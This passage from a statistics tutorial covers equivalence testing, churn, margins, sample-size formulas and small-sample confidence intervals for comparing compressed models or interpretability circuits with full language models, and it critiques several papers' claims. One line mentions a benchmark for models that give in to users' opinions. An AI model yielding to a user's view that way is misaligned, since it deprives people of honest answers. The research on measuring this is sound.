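| 200 | 8 / 6 | 0.79 | −4.1 to +2.1 | not shown | yes |
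| 2,000 | 80 / 60 | 0.11 | −1.97 to −0.03 | yes | yes |
| 20,000 | 800 / 600 | below 0.001 | −1.3 to −0.7 | yes | yes |

With 100 prompts, McNemar's test finds no significant difference, but the data are too limited to show that the replacement's accuracy is within even 5 points of the full model's. With 20,000 prompts, the data clearly show that the replacement is less accurate, but by less than two points. Both compressed versions of Llama-3.3 70B, flagged and unflagged, would count as equivalent to the original within one point.

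A failed equivalence test should be described as "not shown", because the models may well be equivalent. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), which examines a benchmark for models that give in to the user's opinion, reports one such comparison as unresolved. The comparison had few test items, so its margin was 15.2 points. The estimated effect fell inside that margin, but the data were consistent with both a real effect and no effect. Another comparison, on 196 items, passed its margin of 4.5 points with a p-value of 0.0415. That is about the smallest margin a sample of this size can pass unless churn is very low.

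### When being better is also a failure

Engineers who compress a model do not mind if it improves, so they can use a *non-inferiority* test, which uses only the lower edge of the margin. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) requires the whole interval to lie between the two edges for equivalence, but only above the lower edge for non-inferiority. With a 5-point margin, a replacement whose interval ran from +1 to +7 points would be non-inferior but not equivalent.

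An explanation that does better than the full model still fails to match its behaviour. In GPT-2 small, some attention heads lower the logit of the correct name in the indirect object identification (IOI) task. A circuit that left them out could score higher than the model while describing it wrongly, so the test of a circuit's accuracy should be two-sided.

Equal accuracy is still a weak requirement. Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons of compressed models with their originals. In 145 of them, the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right. Ashiri-Prossner and Benjamini distinguish three levels of equivalence for the simpler statistical models they study: similar coefficients, similar predictions for each person, and similar overall accuracy. With suitable margins, each level implies the next, but not the reverse. A claim that a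 circuit works like the model resembles the first level, but comparing accuracies tests only the third.

Churn and top-1 agreement test the middle level, and a one-sided test is enough for them because no replacement can agree with the full model too much. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) takes this approach and certifies an explanation only when the lower confidence limit on its fidelity is above a level the researchers have declared. An explanation with a high average on too few trials is therefore not certified. In the invented data, where churn was 7%, the 200 prompts are enough to show by the same rule that true churn is below 12% (p of about 0.015), but not that it is below 10% (p of about 0.09).

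### Choosing the margin

All of this depends on choosing a margin, and published claims seldom include one. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found that none came with a numerical margin declared in advance. The claims were from method papers, model descriptions and software vendors' documentation.

A small change in the margin can reverse the conclusion. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares language models that differ in how they route each token to specialised parts of the network. Of ten pairs of models, five were equivalent within a margin of 0.02 in the training loss, and all ten were equivalent within 0.03. The paper's "generous" margin of 0.05 is too wide, because it would also count as equivalent the model that the paper uses as an example of a real difference (90% interval −0.041 to −0.025). Someone who chose the margin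 after seeing the intervals could have chosen the result they preferred.

The circuit-size comparison in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) has the same sensitivity. Elimadi trained GPT-2 small further in two ways, with standard training and with adversarial training, which teaches the model to withstand small, harmful changes to its internal representation of the input. Elimadi then measured how many connections a circuit needs to reach a given normalised faithfulness on 200 IOI prompts.

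| Faithfulness required | Standard model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% or 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

A faithfulness target acts as an equivalence margin, since a target of 90% allows a 10% shortfall. At a target of 70%, the standard model appears to have a simpler circuit than the adversarially trained model, but at 95% its circuit is eight times as large as the other's. Elimadi does not count circuits below 85% as faithful, and the advantage of adversarial training at 90% and 95% also appeared in other adversarially trained models and with a second training corpus. The exact circuit sizes are less certain, because they come from a coarse grid and a circuit qualifies once its average score reaches the target. If the lower confidence limit had to reach the target, some of the circuits would have to be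 larger.

A sensible margin is wider than the noise and narrower than any difference that would matter. *Making two action heads agree* (2026) measured both on a control model with two output heads. In control conditions where the true effect was zero, estimates plus their uncertainty reached 1.44%, and the weakest effect the paper treats as real was 5.93%. It uses a margin of 2%. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) bases its margin on the size of a meaningful difference instead. Its better and worse groups of models differed by 30 to 48 points, so it treats differences of under 5 points within a group as negligible. For a circuit, the noise floor gives the lower limit for the margin, and researchers could derive the upper limit from the score a rival explanation would get.

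If there is no natural margin, researchers can instead report the narrowest margin that their data would pass. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this with more than 11,000 paired trials, enough that even a trivial effect would be significant in an ordinary test. For the 200 invented prompts, the narrowest margin is 4.1 points. Readers still have to judge whether a loss of up to 4.1 points matters before they call the models equivalent.

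Declaring a margin does not make an equivalence test valid if the test measures the wrong source of variation. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) asked whether encouraging models to reason longer would help them solve permutation puzzles. Accuracy rose by only 0.6 to 1.2 points, and TOST with a 5-point margin indicated equivalence. However, the test used three runs per condition, all at temperature zero, so it measured only computational noise and left out the variation from choosing different puzzles.

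Guo and colleagues call their own claim of equivalence "suggestive". Each condition had 5,000 puzzles, and they say that McNemar's test on the individual answers would have been stronger. They could not run it because they had not kept a record linking each puzzle's results across conditions. They also point out that 5 points is the smallest gain from extra training that they would expect under the rival theory, so a 5-point margin does not rule out an effect slightly smaller than that.

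## How many examples does a claim of equivalence need?

The 200 invented prompts were enough to show that the replacement model's accuracy is within 4.1 points of the full model's. Showing a narrower margin takes more prompts. How many more depends on the margin, the true difference in accuracy, and churn.

### From churn to a sample size

The net difference $\delta$ is the average of each prompt's score $D$, which is −1 or +1 if only one model is right and 0 otherwise. Squaring turns every −1 into 1, so the average of $D^2$ is the churn, written here as $\rho$. A variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, which gives

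$$\mathrm{Var}(D)=\rho-\delta^2,\qquad SE=\sqrt{\frac{\rho-\delta^2}{n}}$$

If the models differ by only a point or two, $\delta^2$ is at most 0.0004, compared with a churn of 0.07 in the invented data. Nearly all the uncertainty in the net difference therefore comes from churn.

The equivalence test passes when the estimated difference is at least 1.645 standard errors inside both edges of the margin $m$. If the two models are equally accurate, the probability of that is

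$$\text{power}=2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{SE}-1.645\right)-1$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a normally distributed value is less than $z$ standard deviations above its mean. For 80% power, the estimate can land too close to each edge no more than 10% of the time. That makes $\Phi$ equal to 0.9, so $m/SE$ has to be 1.645 + 1.282. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n=\frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\,\rho}{m^2}\approx\frac{8.56\,\rho}{m^2}$$

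Twice the churn takes twice as many prompts, and half the margin takes four times as many.

This assumes that the true difference is zero. If it is not, the estimate tends to land nearer one edge, and the power becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m-|\delta|}{SE}-1.645\right)+\Phi\!\left(\frac{m+|\delta|}{SE}-1.645\right)-1$$

The table shows how many prompts give 80% power at the invented data's churn of 7%.

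| True difference | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 1,500 | 240 |
| 0.5 points | 17,300 | 1,950 | 250 |
| 1 point | impossible | 4,320 | 280 |
| 1.5 points | impossible | 17,300 | 350 |
| 1.9 points | impossible | 431,000 | 450 |

"Impossible" marks the cases where the true difference is at least as large as the margin, so the claim of equivalence is false. When the true difference is smaller than the margin, the claim is true, but the number of prompts needed to show it grows without limit as the difference approaches the margin. If the replacement really is one point worse, as it was on the invented sample, showing equivalence within a 2-point margin takes nearly three times as many prompts as it would if the models were equal.

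With 200 prompts and equal models, the test has about a 70% chance of passing at a 5-point margin and no chance at a 2-point margin. Below about 470 prompts, 1.645 standard errors is more than 2 points, so the test would fail at the 2-point margin even if the wins and losses balanced exactly.

Showing that churn itself is low requires a separate calculation. If true churn is 7%, about 225 prompts give an 80% chance of showing that it is below 12%, and about 560 give the same chance of showing that it is below 10%.

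Zhao, Land and colleagues (2026), in *Shorthand for Thought*, ran equivalence tests on samples that were mostly too small for their margin. They gave common phrases such as "let us verify" a single token each, which shortened the written reasoning of three models by 8.1%, then tested whether accuracy stayed within 2 points on five sets of mathematics problems. Of the 15 combinations of model and problem set, three passed, one showed a real loss, and 11 were inconclusive. The paper describes accuracy as "equivalent or inconclusive" on 14 of 15, which is misleading because only three showed equivalence.

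Zhao and colleagues attribute the inconclusive results mainly to the AIME competitions. Each has only 30 problems, so a problem that only one model solves shifts the difference in scores by 3.3 points, and equivalence within 2 points cannot be shown unless the models hardly ever differ. However, with three models and two AIME sets, AIME can account for at most six of the 11 inconclusive results. At least five came from larger problem sets, one of which has 500 problems.

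### Why both models should answer the same prompts

The calculations above assume that the two models are compared prompt by prompt. If each model answered its own random sample, the variance of the difference would be the sum of the two models' variances, which is about $2p(1-p)$ when both have accuracy $p$. For the invented models, with accuracies of 90% and 89%, that sum is 0.188, compared with a paired variance of 0.070, so pairing reduces the number of prompts needed by a factor of 2.7.

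Two unrelated models would also have a churn of 0.188 if one were right 90% of the time and the other 89%. Pairing therefore saves data to the extent that the two models succeed and fail on the same prompts, and saves none if the replacement resembles the full model only in its accuracy.

Researchers can pair the results only if both models ran on the same prompts and someone saved the individual answers. Singh had to drop 36 published comparisons because the original and compressed models had no test questions in common, which the two accuracy figures alone could not show.

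### Churn in 1,707 published comparisons

The 1,707 comparisons that Singh analysed come from two public collections. The older has 1,398 comparisons, mostly of models that volunteers compressed in 2023. The newer has 309, all of one vendor's compressed versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 to 405 billion parameters. Each comparison covers one task, which may be a single subject within a larger benchmark.

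Median churn was 12.0%, about five times the median absolute net difference of 2.2 points. The ratio was nearly the same in the newer collection (5.19) as in the older one (5.22), although the newer models had about a third as much churn.

The factor of five between churn and the accuracy gap depends on how many questions each comparison has, so it is probably not a property of compression itself. With 198 questions, the size of one of the older comparisons, and the older collection's median churn of 13.7%, the accuracy gap has a standard error of 2.6 points. Half of all such comparisons would show a gap of more than 1.8 points even if compression had no effect on accuracy. The median gap in the older collection was 2.6 points, so sampling noise could account for much of it. With more questions, the noise would shrink and the ratio would probably rise.

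The 198-question comparison, on high-school geography, also had the most churn of the 145 in which the two models had identical accuracy. Both versions scored 42.9%, but compression turned 34 right answers into wrong ones and 34 wrong answers into right ones, together a third of the questions. An exact tie is more likely on a small test, and this case comes from the noisier collection. Across all 145 ties, including the 17 with no churn, median churn was 7.2%.

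Singh then ran two tests on every comparison: an equivalence test with a 2-point margin, and McNemar's test for a difference.

| Collection | Equivalent within 2 points | Significant difference | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older (1,398 comparisons) | 4.9% | 26.5% | 69.2% |
| Newer (309 comparisons) | 17.2% | 6.1% | 77.7% |

The rows add up to slightly more than 100% because a few comparisons passed both tests, with a difference that was real but smaller than two points. Most comparisons had too few questions to support either conclusion. Better compression made significant differences rarer but increased the share of inconclusive comparisons.

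### The required sample sizes, and an error in them

Singh used these churn rates to calculate how many questions each benchmark would need for a 2-point margin and 80% power, assuming a true difference of zero. The table shows some of the figures and adds a corrected column, which the next paragraphs explain.

| Benchmark | Collection | Median churn | Singh's figure | Corrected for 80% power | Saving from pairing |
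|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | newer | 3.4% | 519 | 720 | 14.7× |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | newer | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 | 9.7× |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | newer | 14.1% | 2,186 | 3,030 | 2.4× |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | older | 4.5% | 695 | 960 | 7.1× |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | older | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 | 2.3× |
| MMLU (exam questions) | older | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 | 3.6× |
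| All 1,707 comparisons | both | 12.0% | 1,855 | 2,570 | 4.2× |

Singh's formula is the one derived above, except that it has 0.84 where the derivation has 1.28. The value 0.84 gives a single one-sided test 80% power, but an equivalence test has to pass two of them. If the models are equally accurate, each test fails 20% of the time. At these sample sizes the two never fail together, because one fails when the estimate is too low and the other when it is too high. The procedure therefore fails 40% of the time, so its power is 60% rather than the stated 80%. Singh explains in the appendix why the 1.645 is one-sided but does not discuss the 0.84.

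Reaching 80% power takes 1.39 times as many questions. Singh's figures would be right for a non-inferiority test, which has only one edge. The constant 0.84 is also right for an equivalence test when the true difference is far enough to one side that only the nearer edge matters, as in the lower rows of the earlier table, but the distance to that edge then replaces $m$.

With the corrected constant, certifying equivalence within a given margin takes about 9% more questions than detecting a difference of that size. The constant is 8.56 for equivalence and (1.96 + 0.84)², or 7.85, for detection. Singh says that detection takes more questions, but that follows from using 6.18 as the constant for equivalence.

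### Does a harder task need more examples?

The sample-size formula includes churn but not accuracy. In Singh's example, GPQA needs only about a third as many questions as MMLU because its churn is lower, even though GPQA is harder (the uncompressed models' median accuracy is 37% on GPQA and 49% on MMLU).

The conclusion is right, but GPQA and MMLU are a weak example of it. The numbers of comparisons per benchmark show that every GPQA comparison comes from the newer collection and every MMLU comparison from the older one, so the cruder compression of 2023 may explain some or all of MMLU's higher churn. It is fairer to compare benchmarks within the same collection. In the newer one, MATH needs almost three times as many questions as GPQA, and in the older one, MMLU needs about three times as many as HellaSwag.

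Difficulty does matter at the extremes. Two models that are both right 99% of the time can differ on at most 2% of prompts, because each gets only 1% wrong. A circuit that matched GPT-2 small's 99.3% accuracy on IOI could have churn of at most 1.4%, so about 300 prompts would be enough for a 2-point margin. The claim would be weak, though, because nearly every prompt is too easy to reveal a difference between the two models. A score that also changes on easy prompts, such as the logit difference, would be a stricter test of the circuit.

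On harder tasks, circuits may well need more examples than compressed models do. One of Hsu and colleagues' circuits for completing Python documentation failed on 34% of the prompts that the full model got right. A circuit with 30% churn and the same accuracy as the full model would need about 6,400 prompts to show equivalence within a 2-point margin.

### Were the published claims based on enough questions?

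Singh audited 16 published equivalence claims, none of which had a margin declared in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible". The other six gave a number, but always a measured result, such as the percentage of the original score that the compressed model kept. None of the 16 sources released answers to the individual questions behind its claim, so nobody else could run a paired test.

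Sample size was less of a problem. Singh could not assess five of the claims, four because essential information was missing and one because it concerned a graded score for image captions. For the other 11, Singh supplied a 2-point margin and estimated churn from similar models in the two collections. Ten were tested on enough questions, and at typical churn the surplus was large enough that the corrected constant makes no difference.

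The exception was the paper that introduced GPTQ, a compression method. It reported results on 1,838 questions, but Singh's formula required 2,010. Singh treats this shortfall as uncertain because the requirement falls to 1,364 at the lower quartile of the churn estimates. With the corrected constant, that lower requirement rises to about 1,890, still slightly more than the paper used.

Most of these claims pooled several benchmarks, which gave them thousands of questions, far more than a study of one narrow task with a hundred prompts. Comparing two similar replacements with each other can also take more data than comparing either with the original. In Singh's experiment with GPTQ and AWQ, the two compressed versions of one 7-billion-parameter model differed in accuracy by 0.58 points on 1,000 GSM8K questions, but churn between them was 17.7%. By the corrected formula, showing them equivalent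 within 2 points would take about 3,800 questions.

### The smallest difference a test can detect

Researchers often cannot choose the sample size, because the benchmark already exists or the examples are expensive. They can then turn the calculation round and ask what the sample could detect. The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true difference that a test of a given size would find with a stated power. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, Zhuang and colleagues give the bound

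$$\delta^*\le(1.96+0.84)\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{n}}$$

With 10% churn, that is 8.9 points for 100 questions and 4.0 points for 500. With 7% churn, it is 5.2 points for the 200 invented prompts.

Zhuang and colleagues had to assume a churn of 10% because they had not kept the individual answers. They measured 16 changes after 4-bit compression, each on 500 questions, and the largest was a loss of 3.2 points. They conclude that whether this loss is detectable depends on the actual churn, because the smallest detectable effect is 2.8 points at 5% churn but more than 3.2 points at 10%.

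That uses a planning figure as a significance threshold. The detectable effect is the true difference that a test would find 80% of the time, and a smaller observed difference can still be significant. With 10% churn, the standard error on 500 questions is 1.4 points, so a loss of 3.2 points would have a p-value of about 0.02. The loss would remain significant with churn of up to about 13%. But this was the largest of 16 differences, and one p-value that small would not be surprising even if 4-bit compression had no effect.

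*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (Lin, 2026), a larger study of video models, tested whether a model answers questions about long videos better when a program selects the eight frames it sees than when the frames are evenly spaced. With 200 questions, the minimum detectable effect was between 8.3 and 10.4 points, so a test of that size could not reliably detect the gains of 1 to 5 points that papers in the field typically report. By the formula above, those minimum effects imply churn of roughly 18% to 28%, much higher than for most compressed models.

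Lin first measured four comparisons on 200 questions, then on all 900. Three of the gains had been overestimated on the smaller set, the worst by a factor of 3.8 (6.5 points instead of 1.7). Lin also drew 20,000 random subsets of 200 questions from the full 900, and in 35.8% of them the effect had the opposite sign to that on the full set.

With 900 questions, every frame-selection method Lin tested was equivalent to even spacing within 5 points. At 20% churn, showing equivalence within that margin takes about 690 questions if the true difference is zero. With 200 questions, no result could have passed, because 1.645 standard errors would have been 5.2 points, which is more than the margin. The 900-question result is still consistent with a gain of a few points, about what papers in the field report, so it does not show that selecting frames is useless.

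### Logit differences and KL divergence

The same reasoning works for scores that are not simply right or wrong. Let $D$ be the replacement's score on a prompt minus the full model's, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of $D$ across prompts. Then

$$n=\left(\frac{(1.645+1.282)\,\sigma}{m}\right)^2$$

The margin must be in the same units as the score. Singh gives the same extension (with the constant 0.84) but did not measure $\sigma$ for any graded score, so researchers must estimate it from a small pilot run.

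Suppose the margin for the IOI logit difference is 0.2. If the gap between the two models' logit differences has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts ($\sigma=1$), the test needs about 210 prompts. If $\sigma$ is 2, it needs about 860. The circuit described earlier, whose errors of two units in either direction cancel, has a $\sigma$ of 2. It would probably pass with 860 prompts, despite being wrong by two units on every one of them. The standard deviation is therefore worth reporting alongside the mean difference, as churn is alongside accuracy.

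Normalised faithfulness needs an extra step, because it is a ratio of averages and no per-prompt difference has it as a mean. Researchers can get round this by rearranging the claim. As long as the full model scores higher than the ablated one, saying that a circuit recovers more than 90% of the full model's performance is the same as saying that

$$m(C)-0.9\,m(M)-0.1\,m(\varnothing)>0$$

Each term is an average, so researchers can calculate the left-hand side for each prompt and test its mean in the usual way. The constant in the sample-size formula is then 1.645 + 0.84, because the test is one-sided. The margin is replaced by the amount by which the researchers expect the left-hand side to exceed zero.

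For KL divergence the claim is one-sided too: its average is below some limit $L$. If the true average is $\mu$, this takes

$$n=\left(\frac{(1.645+0.84)\,\sigma}{L-\mu}\right)^2$$

A few prompts with very large divergences can dominate both $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Suppose the divergence is 0.01 on 98% of prompts and 1 on the other 2%. The average is 0.03 and the standard deviation is 0.14, so showing that the average is below 0.05 takes about 290 prompts. A pilot of 50 prompts has a 36% chance of including none of the high-divergence prompts, in which case its standard deviation would be zero and almost any sample would seem large enough. The normal approximation is also poor for data this lopsided, so 290 is only a rough guide.

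### Planning from a pilot

Pilot studies are less misleading for accuracy, but their estimates are still imprecise. Suppose the 200 invented prompts were a pilot for a larger study. Churn was 7%, with a 95% interval of about 4.2% to 11.4%. With a 2-point margin and no true difference in accuracy, the larger study would need anywhere from 900 to 2,440 prompts, depending on the true churn within that interval. If the pilot prompts came from the discovery set, the pilot would probably underestimate churn, because the explanation was fitted to those prompts.

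Zhuang and colleagues propose that, before the study, researchers state the churn they expect. They then keep every individual answer and afterwards calculate the upper 95% limit for the churn they observed. If that limit is higher than the expected churn, they use it to recalculate the detectable effect and reconsider any borderline claims.

A pilot predicts the size of a difference much less reliably than it predicts churn. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, used pilots of 100 arithmetic problems to plan a study. They changed an intermediate value in each problem and checked whether the model's answer changed correctly. They wanted to know whether the success rate looks higher if researchers count only the problems the model originally solved.

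For one DeepSeek model, the pilot found a gap of 3.8 points. Pan and Pan calculated that they would need about 1,800 problems to detect a gap of that size with 80% power. They ran 300, a sixth of that number, and found a statistically significant gap of 6.0 points (p = 0.046).

Even so, 300 problems may have been too few. The required sample size varies with the inverse square of the gap, so if the true gap is 6.0 points, the same calculation gives about 720 problems. A study of 300 would then have had only about an even chance of finding a significant difference. A gap that barely reaches significance in such a study is more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate, because smaller estimates would not have been significant.

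The pilot was too small to measure the gap. For another model, GLM-5.3, the pilot's gap was 8.8 points, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to +19.1. Fewer than 100 problems would have been enough to detect a gap of 19.1 points, but no number would have been enough if the true gap were zero. Pan and Pan calculated that they needed about 400. They ran 1,000 and found a gap of 7.4 points, so the pilot's estimate was fairly accurate in this case.

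Pan and Pan were trying to detect a difference, so they had to guess its size. Researchers planning an equivalence test don't have to estimate this size from the pilot, because they can choose the largest true difference at which they still want a good chance of passing. Half the margin is a cautious choice. With a 2-point margin and 7% churn, this choice requires the 4,320 prompts in the earlier table. With churn at the upper limit of 11.4%, it requires about 7,000, which is feasible for a task with generated prompts, such as IOI.

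## Which error bars hold up with only tens of examples?

The intervals and sample sizes so far assume that a score is normally distributed and allow 1.96 standard errors on either side of it. This is reasonable when the score is an average of many independent results, because by the central limit theorem such an average is approximately normal, whatever the individual results look like. How many results are needed depends on the score, and even 200 prompts can be too few for a replacement model that nearly always agrees with the full model.

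### Why the usual interval fails near 100%

Suppose a replacement picks the same top token as the full model on 98% of prompts. A test on 50 prompts then has a 36% chance of finding no disagreement. If so, the observed rate $p$ is 100%, $p(1-p)$ and the standard error are both zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which excludes the true value. Across all possible samples, the usual 95% interval contains the true 98% only 64% of the time with 50 prompts, 87% with 100 and 91% with 200. This percentage is the method's *coverage*.

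The interval fails because its standard error is calculated from the estimate itself. A sample that happens to contain too few disagreements makes the estimate too high and the standard error too small, so the interval is narrowest when the estimate most overstates agreement.

A milder symptom is an interval that extends past 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) state in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this happens when the share of errors is below $1/(1+n/z^2)$, where $n$ is the number of prompts and $z$ is 1.96. On any test with at least 14 prompts, that means three errors or fewer. Both symptoms appeared when they put the usual error bars on real language models' scores on a 20-question tool-use benchmark.

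### Three intervals for 148 out of 150

In the agent-memory study by Mao and colleagues, the best replacement models agreed with the original on 148 of 150 prompts (98.7%), with 50 prompts from each of three stages. Three standard methods give a usable interval for such a count.

The *Wilson interval* keeps the normal approximation but calculates the standard error differently. For each candidate value of the true rate, it asks whether the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that the candidate value would imply. The candidates that pass form the interval:

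$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\ \pm\ \frac{z}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}$$

The interval's centre is slightly closer to 50% than the observed rate, as if the data included about two extra successes and two extra failures.

The *Clopper–Pearson interval* drops the normal approximation and uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is the true rate at which a result as good as the observed one, or better, would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the corresponding rate for a result as bad or worse. If $B(q;a,b)$ is the point below which a share $q$ of the beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$ lies, the limits for $k$ successes are

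$$B(0.025;\,k,\,n-k+1)\quad\text{and}\quad B(0.975;\,k+1,\,n-k)$$

If every prompt is a success, the upper limit is 100% and the lower limit simplifies to $0.025^{1/n}$.

The third method is Bayesian. It starts from a *prior*, a distribution that describes what the true rate might be before anyone sees the data, and updates it to a *posterior*. With a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the posterior is a beta distribution, and the interval is its middle 95%:

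$$B(0.025;\,k+1,\,n-k+1)\quad\text{to}\quad B(0.975;\,k+1,\,n-k+1)$$

This is a *credible interval*, meaning that, given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside it. Many people wrongly interpret an ordinary confidence interval this way.

| Method | 148 of 150 agree | 50 of 50 agree |
|---|---|---|
| Usual interval | 96.8% to 100.5% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 95.3% to 99.6% | 92.9% to 100% |
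| Clopper–Pearson | 95.3% to 99.8% | 92.9% to 100% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 95.3% to 99.6% | 93.0% to 99.95% |

For 148 out of 150, the three better methods all give a lower limit of 95.3%, which is 1.5 percentage points below the usual interval's. The replacement could therefore disagree with the original on nearly one prompt in twenty. The worst model sizes, with 146 out of 150, have a Wilson interval of 93.3% to 99.0%. The two intervals mostly overlap, and a difference of two prompts is no reason to think that one set of transcoders is more faithful than another.

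The last column also applies to this study. It had two disagreements across three stages, so at least one stage had perfect agreement on its 50 prompts. For that stage alone, the data are consistent with true agreement as low as 93%.

### How the methods compare in simulations

In a simulation, the researcher knows the true accuracy and can count how often an interval contains it, which is the interval's coverage. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%. For each, they generated 200 sets of right and wrong answers at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 datasets in all. They calculated several kinds of interval for every dataset and repeated the experiment with five random seeds, which left very little noise in the coverage figures.

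On 100-question tests, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and they did worse on smaller tests. Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to 95% at every test size. Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary, so they contained the true value more than 95% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single model's accuracy.

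They call the failure of the usual interval "fairly catastrophic". Although the average shortfall is only 2.5 points, it is much larger near 100% accuracy, where researchers hope a faithful replacement will score. The 92.5% is an average over all accuracies, including those in the middle of the range, which cause little trouble.

The Bayesian interval also had an advantage in the main experiments, because the simulated accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior. Under that condition, a credible interval has the right average coverage by construction. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with accuracies drawn from other distributions and with accuracies fixed at 50%, 80% and 95%. A mismatched prior made the Bayesian intervals too wide on small tests, which is safer than too narrow, and the problem faded quickly as the number of questions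 grew.

Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) is the closest thing to a reply, and it tests many more methods on samples of up to 100. The simulated success rates ranged from 2% to 98%, mostly near one end or the other. The table shows the coverage of 95% intervals. The Jeffreys interval is a beta posterior whose prior adds half a success and half a failure instead of one of each. The next subsections explain the bootstrap.

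| Method | 15 examples | 30 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual interval | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 90.4% | 91.4% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 96.0% | 94.6% |
| Jeffreys | 96.3% | 95.0% | 94.7% | 95.4% | 95.1% |

The usual interval did better on random subsets of real benchmark results, probably because accuracies on those benchmarks were less extreme. Its coverage was 84.9% at 15 examples and 94.9% at 100. It is therefore adequate at 100 prompts for a circuit that gets about 70% of them right, but not for one that agrees with the full model 98% of the time.

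The Wilson interval's coverage can also be too low. With 50 prompts and a true rate of 98%, the Wilson interval and the uniform-prior posterior both have 92% coverage, while Clopper–Pearson has 98%. Arawjo's worst result for the Wilson interval was 90.8% coverage, compared with 95.0% for Clopper–Pearson and 16.6% for the usual interval. The two papers prefer Wilson because it is narrower. Clopper–Pearson is a reasonable choice for a claim that an explanation is faithful, because the danger there is a lower limit that is too high, and the extra width is often small. In the 148-of-150 case, the two methods' lower limits agree to a tenth of a percentage point.

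In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) calculates how many examples are needed for an Agresti–Coull interval of a given width. This is a simplified Wilson interval that adds two successes and two failures to the observed counts. If the true rate is 95%, an interval of ±5 percentage points needs 93 examples, and one of ±2.5 points needs 314.

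### Small samples and the net difference

The usual interval for the net difference has the same weakness. If the full model and its replacement get exactly the same 50 prompts right, observed churn is zero, which makes the standard error zero. An equivalence test based on that standard error would pass at any margin, however narrow.

Arawjo recommends a correction by Bonett and Price. As in McNemar's test, $b$ and $c$ count the prompts that only the full model or only the replacement gets right. The method adds one imaginary prompt to each count and then applies the usual formula:

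$$\tilde\delta=\frac{c-b}{n+2},\qquad \tilde\rho=\frac{b+c+2}{n+2},\qquad SE=\sqrt{\frac{\tilde\rho-\tilde\delta^2}{n+2}}$$

For the 200 invented prompts, with $b=8$ and $c=6$, the correction widens the 95% interval from [−4.7, +2.7] points to [−4.9, +2.9] and raises the narrowest margin for equivalence from 4.1 to 4.2 points. The correction matters much more with 50 prompts and no disagreements, where it makes the 90% interval extend 4.5 points either side of zero.

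That is still slightly optimistic. The net difference cannot exceed churn, so a replacement that is 5 points worse must have churn of at least 5%. At 5% churn, the chance of seeing no disagreements in 50 prompts is 7.7%, which is more than the 5% risk the test allows. The exact calculation gives a narrowest margin of 5.8 points. When there are no disagreements, the exact limit on churn is therefore the safer figure to report.

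Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method for paired results instead. It assumes each model has an underlying accuracy and the two models' answers are correlated. The method draws 10,000 random combinations of two accuracies and a correlation from the prior, weights each combination by how well it explains the data, and computes the interval from the weighted draws. In their simulations, this was the only type of method with the right coverage on small samples.

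Those simulations don't look much like a test of a replacement model, which usually has similar accuracy to the original and gives highly correlated answers. Bowyer and colleagues drew the two accuracies independently, so the models differed by 33 points on average, and the typical correlation was modest. When they gave both models the same accuracy, the usual paired interval and the Bayesian one had very similar coverage. The Bayesian method's advantage appeared as the difference in accuracy grew.

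Arawjo also found that the Bayesian method deteriorates beyond about 125 examples, probably because more data rule out more of its 10,000 random combinations, leaving too few to describe the posterior. By a rough calculation, only about five would have substantial weight on the 200 invented prompts. The Bonett–Price interval had better worst-case coverage, at least 90% in every simulated setting, and it runs much faster. The comparison used 300 repetitions, so a coverage figure near 95% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and small differences between methods could be due to chance.

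### The bootstrap, step by step

Many published error bars come from neither formulas nor posteriors but from the *bootstrap*, which estimates how much a score would vary by drawing new samples from the old one. For the net difference on the invented prompts, it works like this:

1. Keep a record for each of the 200 prompts that shows whether the full model was right and whether the replacement was right.
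2. Draw 200 records at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some prompts will appear several times, and about 37% will not appear at all.
3. Calculate the net difference on this resample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Sort the results and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. What remains is the 95% *percentile interval*.

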